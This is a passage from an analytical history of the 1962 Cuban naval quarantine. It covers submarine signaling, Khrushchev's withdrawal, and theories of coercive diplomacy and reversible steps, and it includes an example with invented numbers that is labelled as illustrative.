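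### What written rules could not settle

Kennedy and McNamara could control the Navy without directing every ship or relying entirely on each captain's judgment, because rules of engagement tell officers in advance when they may use force. McNamara approved the rules for the quarantine, which differed little from the Navy's ordinary ones. His questions to Anderson suggest that he did not think the rules were enough.

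Commanders applied similar rules very differently. Lassell's superiors allowed his ships to fire on a vessel or plane that reasonably threatened to attack, but he told his captains to return fire and not to fire first without asking him. Vice Admiral John Hayward, who commanded the group around the carrier *Enterprise*, told his force not to hesitate or ask for instructions. He later said he would have fired on any Cuban plane approaching his ships. Both men were within their authority, and Hayward had reason for haste because Cuba's new missile boats could strike from a distance. But Kennedy could not have known from the rules alone how an officer would respond to a Cuban plane that flew too close.

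McNamara was also right to ask about Russian speakers. Anderson had ordered one for every ship in the quarantine, and Dennison said he would arrange it. That was enough for Anderson, who thought checking each ship was "an overpreoccupation with detail". But some destroyers had no interpreter, including the *Pierce*, which Washington sent to stop the freighter *Marucla*. The *Marucla*'s captain cooperated, so this did no harm, but a Soviet crew might not have understood what the Americans wanted.

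### How to signal a submarine

Submarines were the hardest problem because a submerged crew can only hear, and the Navy usually signaled ships with flags and lamps. Khrushchev had left four submarines near the quarantine line, and Anderson worried more about them than about anything else at sea. On 22 October he warned his fleet commanders to protect their carriers from a surprise submarine attack.

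The next day McNamara asked the Navy how to signal a submerged Soviet submarine to surface. The admirals did not know whether American underwater telephones would work with Soviet equipment, so they suggested practice depth charges, small training explosives that could hit a submarine without damaging it. Kennedy had called the Pentagon to forbid depth charge attacks meant to force a submarine to the surface. After talking to McNamara, he allowed the practice charges, according to the National Security Archive.

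McNamara and the State Department official U. Alexis Johnson were still working on the procedure at 1:30 a.m. American ships would drop four or five of the small charges, sometimes with a sonar signal, and a submarine that heard them was to surface heading east. Johnson sent the notice to Moscow overnight in a telegram that the State Department lists under 24 October.

According to the National Security Archive's transcript of that morning's ExComm meeting, Johnson said the Soviet government had not acknowledged the message. He doubted that it could have reached the submarines in time, and McNamara thought it almost certainly had not. McNamara also expected the sonar signal to fail, which left the explosions as the only instruction to surface. The advisers therefore knew that a Soviet captain might hear the charges without knowing what they meant.

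Kenneth O'Donnell, an aide to the president, asked what would happen if the submarine did not come up. Kennedy wanted to wait, because he would much rather the first American attack be on a merchant ship than on a Soviet submarine. Taylor assured him that the Navy would attack only if a submarine was in a position to strike an American ship during an interception. McNamara then said that trying to put off an attack would be extremely dangerous. A submarine's torpedoes might outrange the Navy's sonar, and he had little confidence in protecting the ships "if we restrict the commander on the site in any way". Kennedy told them to proceed.

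On submarines, McNamara was now making the Navy's argument. When a freighter ignored a signal, a destroyer could follow it while someone telephoned Washington, but a destroyer captain who waited for permission to attack a submarine might lose his ship. McNamara still wanted to control force where there was time to control it, but a mistake involving a submarine could do the most damage.

Even this much central planning may not have reached the ships. McNamara told Kennedy that helicopters from the *Essex* would try to drive away a submarine near the *Gagarin* and *Kimovsk*. Recalling the events a quarter of a century later, Christiansen told Bouchard that nobody had informed the *Essex* of a submarine near the *Gagarin* or ordered it to hunt one there. If he was right, Kennedy spent some of his most anxious minutes on a plan that the admiral who was supposed to carry it out had not heard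 about.

After that the White House concentrated on the merchant ships. By 26 October the Navy had identified three long-range Soviet submarines in the quarantine area, and hunting them produced the closest contact between American and Soviet forces at sea. Washington could receive reports from the pursuing aircraft in real time, but Bouchard found no evidence that Kennedy or his advisers tried to direct the pursuit. Captain William Houser, Gilpatric's military assistant, recalled that they regarded the pursuit as a support operation. The Navy was enthusiastic, and Anderson said afterwards that the submarines had given his forces perhaps their first chance since the Second World War "to exercise at their trade".

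Soviet submariners later said they had never received the surfacing procedure, so they had not been told that the practice charges exploding near their hulls were signals to surface. American destroyers were circling above them. Vadim Orlov, an officer on the submarine B-59, compared it to sitting in a metal barrel being beaten with a sledgehammer. He recalled that on 27 October his captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might already have started and ordered the crew to prepare their nuclear torpedo, before other officers calmed him down and the submarine surfaced. Other Soviet officers have doubted that Savitsky gave this order. But all four submarines carried a nuclear torpedo, and the American officers dropping the charges did not know it.

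The practice charges were the mildest way the Navy had to force a meeting with a submarine, and the ships could stop dropping them at any moment, but this was clear only to people who had read the notice. Better control from the Pentagon would not have solved that problem, because only the Soviet government could tell its captains what the explosions meant. Washington could have waited for Moscow to confirm that it had told them. Kennedy's announcement gave Soviet freighters 39 hours to receive new orders, whereas the submarine procedure went out only hours before the Navy expected to use it.

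The hunt for Soviet submarines continued after 28 October, when Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles and Dennison told his ships to take no forceful action against shipping. Two days later, the submarine B-130, under Captain Nikolai Shumkov, surfaced near the destroyer *Blandy*. Its diesel engines were broken, and it could not recharge its batteries properly or outrun the destroyers. A Soviet tug towed it home.

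## Did the quarantine get the missiles out of Cuba?

While the quarantine kept more missiles from reaching Cuba, Soviet crews finished the sites for the medium-range R-12s already there. On 28 October, four days after the quarantine took effect, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. By then Kennedy had also begun moving forces for an invasion, sent a private warning and made concessions, and historians have credited each of these with influencing Khrushchev's decision. Soviet notes of Khrushchev's meetings, which scholars have published since the 1990s, help show the order of these events, but not exactly how much each one mattered.

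### What the Navy stopped and what the crews finished

The quarantine's clearest success was against the longer-range R-14. The ships carrying the R-14 missiles turned back on 23 October, so the launch sites never received them. According to an intelligence estimate in the State Department's collection, the sites near Guanajay would be ready between 1 and 15 December, though another State Department document gave 15 to 30 December for the second site. In *Memorandum from Cline to McCone, November 3*, Ray Cline, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, reported that none of the three R-14 sites had become operational.

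The R-12s were already in Cuba, and work on their sites hardly slowed.

| Date of report | R-12 sites | R-14 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 19 October | Analysts judge two operational; McNamara doubts it | Under construction |
| 26 October | Work largely on schedule | Work largely on schedule |
| 27 October | Five of six appear fully operational | Three under construction |
| 28 October | All 24 launchers judged operational | Work continuing at a rapid pace |

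The entry for 26 October comes from the CIA's daily summary for the ExComm, the State Department's *Memorandum prepared for the NSC Executive Committee, October 26*, which used photographs from the quarantine's second day. The next summary, the State Department's *Memorandum prepared for the NSC Executive Committee, October 27*, lists three of the four sites at San Cristóbal and both at Sagua la Grande as apparently ready. The U.S. Navy's report lists all six as operational that day.

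By 28 October, according to the State Department's *Supplement 8 to Joint Evaluation* (1962), analysts believed that the Soviets could fire 24 missiles within six to eight hours of a decision to launch. The analysts still had no direct knowledge of nuclear warheads in Cuba but thought it prudent to assume that the missiles had them. The Soviet commander later put the number of operational missiles at only six to eight. The Americans were judging launchers and equipment from the air, so they may have overestimated how many missiles were ready.

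The delay also gave the Soviets time to improve their air defenses. All 24 antiaircraft missile sites had missiles on their launchers by 23 October. But the CIA (1964) later found that the sites' radars showed no general activity until 26 October and that a command network linking the sites appeared only on the 27th. That day a U-2 was lost over eastern Cuba, most likely to a missile from one of these sites. Antiaircraft guns and trenches had appeared around many of the R-12 sites in the previous few days, and crews were getting better at hiding their equipment.

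Taylor's "now or never" argument for an immediate strike was therefore partly right. An attack at the end of October would have faced more ready launchers and better defenses than one on 20 October, but no date would have been safe. Cline estimated that, in an emergency, a missile unit could have prepared at least one missile about 18 hours after reaching a surveyed site. The Soviets never tried this, but an American pilot could not have assumed that they wouldn't.

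### How Khrushchev came to withdraw

Khrushchev was already considering withdrawal on 25 October, the second day of the quarantine. Notes on that day's Presidium meeting by Aleksei Serov, a party official, appear in the Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962). According to them, Khrushchev told his colleagues that the missiles in Cuba might have to be dismantled, and that in return the Americans should give firm guarantees not to attack the island. He denied that this was cowardice or capitulation, since the Soviet Union could strike the United States from its own territory. He considered removing the R-12s and leaving the other missiles, and said that missiles could return to Cuba later if necessary. According to the second set of notes, from the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union, he was also willing to let United Nations inspectors verify the dismantling.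 His colleagues agreed.

This is the best evidence for the quarantine's effect, because on 25 October Khrushchev had received neither the private warning nor any American offer about the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. The U.S. Naval Institute's *25 Years After Blink* (1987) credits the quarantine with a major role in turning the Soviets around. Yet the Navy was doing him little direct harm, because he had already recalled most of the weapons ships, and food and oil were still reaching Cuba. According to Serov's notes, Khrushchev was thinking about what might come next, saying that the Americans were threatening an economic blockade and would fire if Soviet forces did. The quarantine probably influenced him mainly as a sign that Kennedy would act and might go further.

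Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private offer the next day. According to the extracts in the State Department's records, he proposed that Soviet ships would carry no weapons to Cuba. He said that if the United States declared it would not invade, Soviet "military specialists" would no longer need to stay on the island.

On 27 October Khrushchev raised his demands. The Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) records him saying that he did not think the Americans would bring themselves to attack at once, although he could not be sure. He believed they had meant to settle accounts with Cuba and had since reconsidered. He saw that he had to give the Americans some satisfaction to end the conflict. But if they also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, he said, the Soviet Union would "end up victorious". In the message Moscow radio broadcast that afternoon, he asked for the removal of the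 missiles in Turkey but did not mention Pakistan.

Steadily growing pressure does not easily explain this new demand, because after several days of the quarantine Khrushchev was less afraid of an attack than on the night of Kennedy's speech. Kennedy's care to avoid a clash at sea may have reassured him and left him calm enough to bargain.

Officials in Washington learned of the loss of the U-2 on the afternoon of 27 October. A Marine brigade had sailed from the West Coast toward Panama, and that evening McNamara announced the recall of 14,215 air reservists, enough for 24 transport squadrons. At 8:05 p.m. Kennedy answered Khrushchev's private letter and released his reply to the press. He offered to lift the quarantine and promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their weapons under United Nations supervision.

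Robert Kennedy also met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that evening. In *Thirteen Days* he recalled saying that the president needed a commitment by the next day, and that the Americans would remove the bases if the Soviets did not. He told Dobrynin that the Jupiter missiles would also leave Turkey, as long as Moscow kept the promise secret.

Khrushchev opened the Presidium meeting on 28 October by saying that Soviet forces had orders to retaliate if the Americans attacked, and that the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the missiles. He then started dictating letters to Kennedy and Castro. The Wilson Center's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) records Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy only in the continuation of the session. If the notes follow the order of events, neither Robert Kennedy's private warning nor his secret promise about Turkey produced the decision, though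 both could have strengthened it. The notes are too short, and their numbering too irregular, for this to be certain. The archive's editors think Khrushchev had probably concluded that Kennedy's patience had run out.

Fear of an American attack therefore best explains why Khrushchev gave way on 28 October, and the American promise not to invade Cuba best explains why he could accept the terms. He had raised the idea of such a promise with his colleagues on 25 October and with Kennedy the next day, and it let him say that the missiles had protected Cuba. Lifting the blockade was also part of the exchange, according to the Cold War International History Project's introduction to the Soviet documents. For Kennedy, ending the blockade was a smaller concession than offering something new.

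The public learned about the Jupiter deal later. On 30 October Robert Kennedy returned a formal letter in which Khrushchev had mentioned the deal, and said that publishing it could ruin his own political career. Theodore Sorensen, who edited *Thirteen Days* after Robert Kennedy's death, admitted at a Moscow conference in 1989 that he had removed an explicit reference to the deal, according to Thomas Blanton in the bulletin of the Cold War International History Project. Earlier readers therefore had good reason to give pressure too much credit for the missiles' removal.

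### George's theory of coercive diplomacy

*The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (George, Hall and Simons, 1971), a study of how governments use threats, compares the crisis with American policy in Laos and Vietnam. In the chapter on Cuba, the political scientist Alexander George argued that the blockade was a weak way to make Khrushchev remove missiles already on the island, but a much stronger way to stop him from sending more.

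The expanded 1994 edition of George and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* contains a fuller version of the theory. Coercive diplomacy means persuading an opponent to stop or undo something by threatening punishment if he refuses. If a government uses force at all, it uses just enough to show it is willing to use more. George avoided Schelling's word "compellence" because it also covers blackmail, in which the side making threats is the aggressor. He also thought the word implied relying too much on threats, when persuasion and compromise might be needed as well.

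For George, a full ultimatum has a specific demand, a deadline and a threatened punishment. Governments often leave some of these out, and he named the results according to how hard they press:

- **Try-and-see:** the government makes its demand, takes one limited step and waits to see whether it works before deciding on another. It sets no deadline.
- **Gradual turning of the screw:** the government says from the start that it will raise the pressure step by step, and then does so. It still sets no deadline.
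- **Ultimatum:** the government demands compliance by a certain time and threatens strong punishment. In a tacit ultimatum, it conveys the deadline or the threat indirectly, for example by moving troops.

George classed the first days of the quarantine as "try-and-see". In his speech of 22 October, Kennedy demanded the removal of the missiles and called the quarantine an initial step, but he set no deadline and only hinted at what would follow. George thought Kennedy's two aims conflicted, because the precautions that kept a clash at sea from starting a war also weakened the pressure on Khrushchev. The Presidium notes of 27 October, which George could not have read in 1971, support this. They show Khrushchev concluding that the Americans had probably decided against an attack.

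At the end of the week, George argued, Kennedy improvised a tacit ultimatum and joined it to an offer. He thought the offer was a real concession but would not have been enough without the threat. Timing also mattered, because Kennedy would have had to concede more if he had bargained before Khrushchev believed in his determination. Robert Kennedy told the White House aide Arthur Schlesinger that concessions "must come at the end of negotiations, not at the beginning". On this view, the quarantine's main use was to show determination by means "short of more dangerous, irreversible military actions", so that Khrushchev would take the later threat and offer seriously.

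Kennedy also made the task easier by limiting his demand. George's theory predicts more resistance when a government demands more, because the opponent has more to lose by complying. Kennedy wanted the missiles out and did not insist on Castro's fall, so Khrushchev could comply and still tell his colleagues that he had saved Cuba.

Later evidence changes parts of this account. George wrote that nobody had linked an ultimatum to the blockade during the planning, but the minutes of 20 October show that Dillon and McCone each proposed a 72-hour limit. Kennedy left it out of his speech, so when he later gave an ultimatum, he was returning to an idea he had already heard. If the Presidium notes are in the right order, Kennedy's public letter and the military preparations did more than Dobrynin's report to make Moscow feel the threat.

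It is also unclear whether Kennedy would have carried out the threat. George said that the crisis ended before anyone could find out. On 27 October Kennedy told his advisers that an invasion would look bad if the record showed that a trade for the missiles in Turkey could have avoided it. In a letter that Bundy read out in 1987, Rusk said that Kennedy had prepared another way out that night. Rusk had arranged for Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, to be ready to ask U Thant to propose the Turkish trade in public, so that Kennedy could accept it. This account rests on Rusk's memory 25 years later, but it fits what Kennedy said on the tapes.

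George warned against explaining a success afterward by saying that the threat must have been strong enough. That explanation only restates the result unless there is evidence of how both sides reached their decisions. Some such evidence now exists for Cuba, and it supports the view that the quarantine came first and that other steps, including a threat and an offer, then got the missiles removed. It cannot show whether the same threat and offer would have worked without the quarantine.

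### Was the blockade too dangerous?

Critics can object that the blockade brought armed forces together and kept them there. The worst example at sea came when the US Navy dropped practice depth charges near Soviet submarines that carried nuclear torpedoes. Flights over Cuba were also dangerous, but Kennedy needed them daily to see whether work on the missiles had stopped. On 27 October, a few hours after the U-2 was lost, gunners fired on low-flying American planes. The Joint Chiefs had prepared to bomb one or all of the antiaircraft missile sites within two hours of such a loss and, if the fighting grew, to launch a full air strike within 12 hours. Kennedy did not order the reprisal.

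Some accidents had little to do with Cuba. That same day another U-2 strayed over Siberia, and the American fighters sent up over Alaska to protect it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. Blanton concludes that luck helped to prevent a war. Any method that depends on waiting carries this risk, because such an accident could happen on each extra day of the confrontation.

An air strike would very probably have been worse than the quarantine. It would have killed Soviet soldiers and might still have left some missiles intact, and an invading force would have faced short-range nuclear weapons. McNamara learned of those weapons only in 1992, when the Soviet general Anatoly Gribkov mentioned them at a conference in Havana.

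A strike would not have avoided the encounters at sea either, because the Joint Chiefs meant to blockade the island as well. American destroyers would still have hunted the same submarines, but the United States would already have attacked Soviet troops.

The objection is stronger if the alternative is a private offer with no blockade. Khrushchev was ready by 25 October to trade the missiles for a promise not to attack Cuba, and Kennedy could have proposed that trade on the 16th. But Khrushchev described the trade as a response to American pressure, and he asked for more when he thought an attack was less likely. A private offer would also have given his crews more time to work without anyone watching the sea routes. It might have worked, but the Presidium notes suggest Kennedy would have had to concede more.

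### From suspension to the end of the quarantine

After 28 October, Kennedy eased the quarantine in stages and kept the means to tighten it again. The Navy had already stopped boarding ships. From first light on 30 October, while U Thant visited Havana to arrange inspections, it also stopped intercepting or challenging them, and Kennedy suspended flights over Cuba. The destroyers stayed at sea and moved that day to a new line closer to Cuba. The Soviet captains were cautious too. By 31 October the U.S. Navy counted four Soviet-bloc ships lying still at the 500-mile line, although nobody had orders to stop them.

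U Thant came back without inspection rights, and that evening Anderson ordered the quarantine to resume at daybreak, with no boardings unless the Joint Chiefs approved them. Late on 1 November the tanker *Grozny* began moving toward Cuba, and three other ships soon followed. The Navy had instructions to let them pass.

Photographs taken on 1 November showed that the Soviets had dismantled, or were dismantling, all the known R-12 sites, apparently bulldozing the launch pads. Castro still refused inspections on Cuban soil, so the Soviet negotiators suggested that the Navy count the missiles at sea and gave the Americans a list of nine ships. The destroyers that had enforced the quarantine then searched for the departing missiles.

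Counting the missiles at sea required the cooperation of Soviet crews. In the first attempt, on 8 November, the crew of the freighter *Volgoles* refused a request from the destroyer *Perry* to uncover their missiles. Gilpatric instructed the Navy to tell crews in future that the Soviet government had already agreed, and not to ask them to break the inner seals around the missiles. The next morning the crew of the *Volgoles* rolled back the canvas. The final count of 42 matched the number the Soviets had declared, although the Joint Chiefs had estimated at the end of October that there were 48 R-12s in Cuba.

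The remaining dispute was over the IL-28 bombers, which Soviet crews were still assembling at the start of November. Soviet negotiators pressed hard for an end to the quarantine and a formal promise not to invade Cuba. By 13 November the Americans had decided to lift the quarantine if the bombers left. If the Soviets refused, the Navy would start boarding ships again, first one from outside the Soviet bloc, then one from the bloc, and then a Soviet ship.

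This threat was becoming less credible. Anderson noted on 13 November that sixteen bloc ships had turned back since the quarantine began and that none with a suspicious cargo had tried to cross the line. But seventeen more were on their way and might have weapons below deck, and he wanted to show that the Navy was still willing to search them. Kennedy and McNamara doubted that a destroyer could stop a ship by force without sinking it or hurting the crew. According to the University of Toronto's *November 20*, a digest of Canadian diplomatic papers, members of the Organization of American States still supported Washington but had become less enthusiastic about the quarantine, and protests were growing in Mexico, Chile and Argentina.

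Khrushchev settled the matter on 20 November by promising to withdraw all the bombers within 30 days and let the Americans count them as they left. In a statement published by PBS as *End of the Cuban Naval Quarantine, 1962* (1962), Kennedy said he had ordered McNamara to lift the quarantine that afternoon. He did not wait for the bombers to leave, since he could send the destroyers back if Khrushchev broke his word. A formal promise not to invade would have been harder to take back, and the Americans had decided to withhold it until they could check that no new offensive weapons were reaching Cuba.

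## When does a coercive step that can be taken back beat one that cannot?

The Soviets removed their missiles from Cuba, but that does not prove Kennedy was right to start with a step he could take back, since a bad gamble can succeed. Whether a reversible first step makes sense in general depends on what it gains the side taking it and what the opponent infers from it. Schelling and several economists made the case for starting with one, and later work on signaling explains why an opponent may not take it seriously.

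### Leaving the last chance to the other side

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling borrowed the idea of the "last clear chance" from accident law. If one driver could still have stopped before a collision and the other could not, the law holds the first driver responsible. Schelling thought that when two governments dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that leaves the other with the last chance to turn aside.

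In deterrence, a government can fairly easily leave the other side the last chance to avoid a clash, by putting troops in the way and waiting. In compellence, the side making the threat has to act first, so it tends to keep that last chance itself. If a man threatens to throw a bomb unless somebody moves, nobody believes him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Schelling also recalls a film in which a pirate holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where some money is hidden. The captive says nothing, and the pirate's mate laughs because the captive could not tell them if he were dead.

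A blockade avoids much of this difficulty. Schelling compares it to the way landlords get rid of tenants. They rarely throw a family out, which could start a fight, but they can turn off the water and electricity and let the family decide to go. The harm from a blockade builds slowly, so the victim never faces a single outrage that it has to answer. In June 1945, President Truman got French troops to leave the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, which they had refused to do, by telling Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left.

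In October 1962 Moscow could leave its missiles in Cuba and wait, so Kennedy had to make the next move. On Schelling's account, the quarantine let Kennedy wait too, because once the destroyers were at sea, Moscow had to decide whether its ships would sail on. Kennedy had announced the quarantine so publicly that the Navy could hardly step aside, but Moscow could still recall its ships by radio. Schelling wrote that if the ships had been beyond recall, the blockade would only have prepared an inevitable clash. Within hours of Kennedy's speech, the Presidium ordered ships to turn back.

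The quarantine did not fully leave the next move to Khrushchev. Arnold Horelick, whose 1964 analysis Schelling quotes with approval, noted that the Navy might still have had to fire first if Khrushchev defied it. A freighter that ignored a signal could keep sailing until a destroyer fired, so the last chance to avoid violence would pass back to the Americans. Kennedy had this problem in mind when he worried about what would happen if a Soviet captain refused a search. The missiles already in Cuba were a bigger problem, because their crews could keep working without challenging the quarantine, which left the next move to Kennedy.

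Schelling added two conditions for any compellent step. It needs some kind of deadline: "Too little time, and compliance becomes impossible; too much time, and compliance becomes unnecessary." The coercer must also be able to stop the pressure when the opponent complies, because otherwise the opponent gains nothing by complying. This is a reason for reversibility separate from caution. Kennedy could offer to lift the quarantine, but after an air strike he could only have promised not to order another.

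### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of reversible choices by studying decisions about land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a plan for a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. A government that waits can still build the road next year, but it cannot bring back the trees once it builds. Keeping the forest therefore has value beyond people's enjoyment of it in the meantime, because the government may learn something before it has to commit.

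A reversible step has this extra value even for a planner who cares only about the average result. Henry proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average, and then picks the plan that looks best, will choose the irreversible option too often. This method ignores the planner's ability to wait, see how things turn out, and act differently in each case.

The OECD lists three conditions for waiting to have value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and an opportunity to learn more. Learning more helps only if it can change what a president does next. If he is going to bomb whatever the opponent does, a week of blockade teaches him nothing he will use and gives the opponent an extra week. The same is true if he would never bomb.

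Kennedy's reasoning on 20 October met this test in principle, because he planned to decide whether to bomb based on news from the missile sites. He did not strike even though work there continued. By then he had unexpectedly learned that Khrushchev might trade the missiles for a promise not to invade Cuba.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. Environmental economists encountered this problem with pollution, since a government that delays controls until it knows more may find that the damage can't be repaired. The Soviet crews finishing launchers in Cuba were doing this kind of damage, and Taylor's "now or never" was essentially the same objection to waiting. The theory therefore contains no general rule in favor of waiting. Policymakers have to compare what they might learn by waiting with what they will lose, which requires numbers or at least guesses.

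### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented, not estimates for 1962. A president wants an opponent to remove some missiles. A strike now would bring a loss of 5, in casualties and lost allies, and a 20 percent risk of a war that would add a loss of 100. His expected loss is 5 + 0.20 × 100 = 25.

A quarantine costs 2 and carries a 2 percent risk that an incident at sea starts the same war, so it begins with an expected loss of 2 + 0.02 × 100 = 4. In the other 98 percent of cases, the opponent concedes with probability p, and the president loses nothing more. If the opponent refuses, the president strikes after all. The opponent has had time to prepare, so the risk of war from the strike has grown to 30 percent, and the late strike has an expected loss of 5 + 30 = 35. The whole plan therefore has an expected loss of

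4 + 0.98 × 35 × (1 − p) = 4 + 34.3(1 − p).

The average loss from starting with the quarantine is less than 25 when p, the chance of a concession, is above about 0.39, so the president should start with the quarantine if he thinks p is higher than that. If he is sure of a refusal, the quarantine is a mistake, because he will lose 38.3 on average instead of 25.

| Change to the example | Expected loss from the quarantine | Quarantine is better if p exceeds |
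|---|---|---|
| None | 4 + 34.3(1 − p) | 0.39 |
| Delay does not make the later strike riskier (20 percent) | 4 + 24.5(1 − p) | 0.14 |
| Delay makes it much riskier (50 percent) | 4 + 53.9(1 − p) | 0.61 |
| An incident at sea is likelier (10 percent) | 12 + 31.5(1 − p) | 0.59 |
| Both of the last two | 12 + 49.5(1 − p) | 0.74 |

Much of the ExComm's debate was about the entries in this table. Taylor and LeMay thought delay would make a later strike much worse. McNamara asked about signals and warning shots to keep the risk of an incident small. A rise in that risk from 2 to 10 percent weakens the case for a quarantine as much as a large rise in the danger of the later strike does.

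The example can also illustrate Henry's point about averages. Suppose that p is 0.5 and that living with the missiles would mean a loss of 60. A president who had to fix his whole plan on the first day would strike at once, for a loss of 25. His loss would be 38.3 if he imposed a quarantine and then struck regardless of the opponent's answer, and 33.4 if he imposed one and then accepted whatever the opponent did. A president who can see the opponent's answer before deciding whether to strike should start with the quarantine, because his expected loss is then only about 21. The chance to learn reduces the expected loss from starting with a quarantine by about 12, from 33.4.

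These calculations leave out a good deal. They assume that a strike would settle the matter, though nobody could promise Kennedy that it would. They allow only one decision after the quarantine, but he could also have added fuel to the list of banned goods or offered a trade. They also treat p as a fact about the opponent, when it depends heavily on what the opponent expects the president to do next.

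### Why a cheap step may not persuade

A leader who would never fight still has reason to say he would, and his opponent knows this, so words alone prove little. A government can make a threat believable by making it hard for itself to back out, an idea that *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces to Schelling's work in the 1950s. In his 1966 book, Schelling used this idea to challenge a principle then popular in the Defense Department, that the country should have plenty of options. He wrote that some options are an embarrassment, because an opponent who sees a way out for the United States will expect the country to take it.

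In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make a threat credible. "Sinking costs" means spending money up front, for example by mobilizing troops. The money is gone whether or not a war follows, and a leader who cared little about the dispute would not have spent it. "Tying hands" requires no spending at first but makes it damaging to back down later. The usual example is a public promise that voters will punish a leader for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war.

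A step that is easy to take and withdraw has option value, but it is a poor signal of resolve for the same reason, since a president with no intention of fighting could order it too and drop it when it failed. In the invented example, suppose the opponent would concede with probability 0.6 if he took the quarantine for the first move of a determined president, and 0.3 if he took it for the most the president would dare. The expected loss is then about 18 in the first case and 28 in the second, so the same quarantine is better than a strike in the first case and worse in the second.

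Kennedy paired destroyers he could recall with a televised demand he could not take back. Schelling made this point when he wrote that the Navy could physically have avoided an encounter but diplomatically could not. A reversible step is useful when it is easy to reverse if the opponent complies and hard to reverse if he does not. A commander can have both at once because different things make it easy and hard, in this case the ships' mobility and the public demand.

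The speech itself may have done little to persuade Moscow. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) argues that leaders rarely suffer politically at home for going back on a threat, and that authoritarian governments do not read democratic threats in the way audience cost theory predicts. Malinovsky's first reaction fits this argument fairly well. He guessed that Kennedy's coming speech was an election stunt, treating American domestic politics as a reason to take it less seriously.

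Spending more can make a threat more believable, but it may have to be a lot more. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two kinds of cost to Fearon's sunk costs and tied hands. Installment costs fall due later and must be paid regardless, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are ones that a government has already paid but can partly recover if it carries out its threat. In Quek's experiments, small costs made a threat more believable only if they were reducible, while the other three kinds had to be high. Keeping warships on station is mostly an installment cost, and it was a modest one for the large American navy of 1962. The troops and aircraft that Kennedy was gathering for an invasion come closer to a reducible cost, because an invasion would have put them to use.

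Making a weak step more dangerous may make it more convincing, and Schelling thought the quarantine worked partly because it threatened a naval clash with large diplomatic stakes. But in the example, a president who expects a concession half the time at a 2 percent risk of war would need to expect one about 71 percent of the time to justify running a 10 percent risk. Kennedy gave up some pressure to avoid some risk when he let the tanker *Bucharest* through, and on these figures the pressure would have had to be very effective to be worth keeping.

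### Committing too much and too little

Slantchev (2005) points out in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* that mobilizing troops both sinks costs and ties hands. The government must pay for the troops whether or not it fights, and their presence makes it more likely to win a war, so fighting becomes more attractive compared with backing down.

Slantchev analyzes this question with a model of two states and one piece of territory. The defender decides how many forces to mobilize without knowing how much the challenger wants the territory. The challenger then either backs down or mobilizes too. If it mobilizes, the defender can give way or stand firm, and if the defender stands firm, the challenger decides whether to attack.

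In one of his numerical cases, the territory is worth 0.6 to the defender and anything from 0 to 1 to the challenger, who would lose little by going to war. The defender does best by mobilizing 0.25. Challengers who value the territory at less than 0.36 stay out, and those who value it at 0.55 or more mobilize so heavily that the defender gives way. Those in between mobilize and fight, so war breaks out 19 percent of the time. If the defender knew that he faced a challenger with a value of 0.5, he would mobilize about 0.37, and the challenger would back down. Having mobilized only 0.25, he is too committed to give way and too weak to deter such a challenger. By the time the fighting starts, neither side is mistaken about the other, but both have mobilized to the point where they do better by fighting than by giving way.

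A limited quarantine could fall into the same gap. Kennedy had staked his credibility on getting the missiles out, but after four days Khrushchev thought an immediate attack unlikely and demanded more. The model suggests that Kennedy needed either a smaller commitment or much more force, and on 27 October he was adding force. But the model leaves out bargaining, so either one side gets the whole territory or there is a war, whereas Kennedy also made the terms easier to accept.

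In Slantchev's model, crises that end peacefully tend to involve more mobilization than those that end in war, which is a reason to back a mild first step with visible preparations for a harsher one. These preparations can also be reversible, since a Marine brigade that has sailed toward Cuba can sail home. Bluffing can also succeed, contrary to Fearon's model. In a second numerical case, 13 percent of the challengers who mobilize would not attack, but the defender gives way to all of them because resisting would mean war 87 percent of the time. Khrushchev likewise did not have to be certain that Kennedy would bomb Cuba in order to back down, and historians are not certain that Kennedy would have done so.

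### North Vietnam, 1965

The failure that people most often compare with the Cuban success began less than three years later. In March 1965 President Lyndon Johnson, who had sat in the ExComm as vice president, began a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam to make its government stop supporting the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. The bombing started in the southern part of North Vietnam and gradually moved north, sparing the main cities at first, and Johnson paused it several times to invite talks. George called this approach the gradual turning of the screw. North Vietnam sent more troops south. Johnson ended the campaign in November 1968 without getting what he wanted, and North Vietnamese forces took Saigon in 1975.

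Schelling noticed how Cuba and Vietnam differed before anyone knew the result in Vietnam. In Cuba it was clear what the Americans wanted and that the Soviets could do it, and fairly clear how long it would take and how to check. In Vietnam, Washington may not have known how far North Vietnam controlled the Vietcong or which kinds of help mattered most to them, and the North Vietnamese may not have known either. A demand for a result, such as a quieter war in the South, is hard to meet even for a willing government, and compliance is hard for anyone else to verify.

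The timing of the bombing did not fit the demand either. Schelling observed that a government cannot sensibly bomb for six weeks and promise to stop once the insurgents have been quiet for six months. The bombing also made it harder for North Vietnam to give in, because everybody would have seen it as surrender if the North had called off the insurgents under attack. Schelling thought vague or private demands might ease this problem. The secret promise about the Jupiters had done something similar for Kennedy.

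In the example's terms, p was low for reasons that signaling could not change. North Vietnam's leaders wanted to unite the country under their rule more than the United States wanted to stop them, and gradual pressure gave them time to disperse their supplies and build air defenses. With p at 0.1, the measured opening loses about 35, while the strike loses 25.

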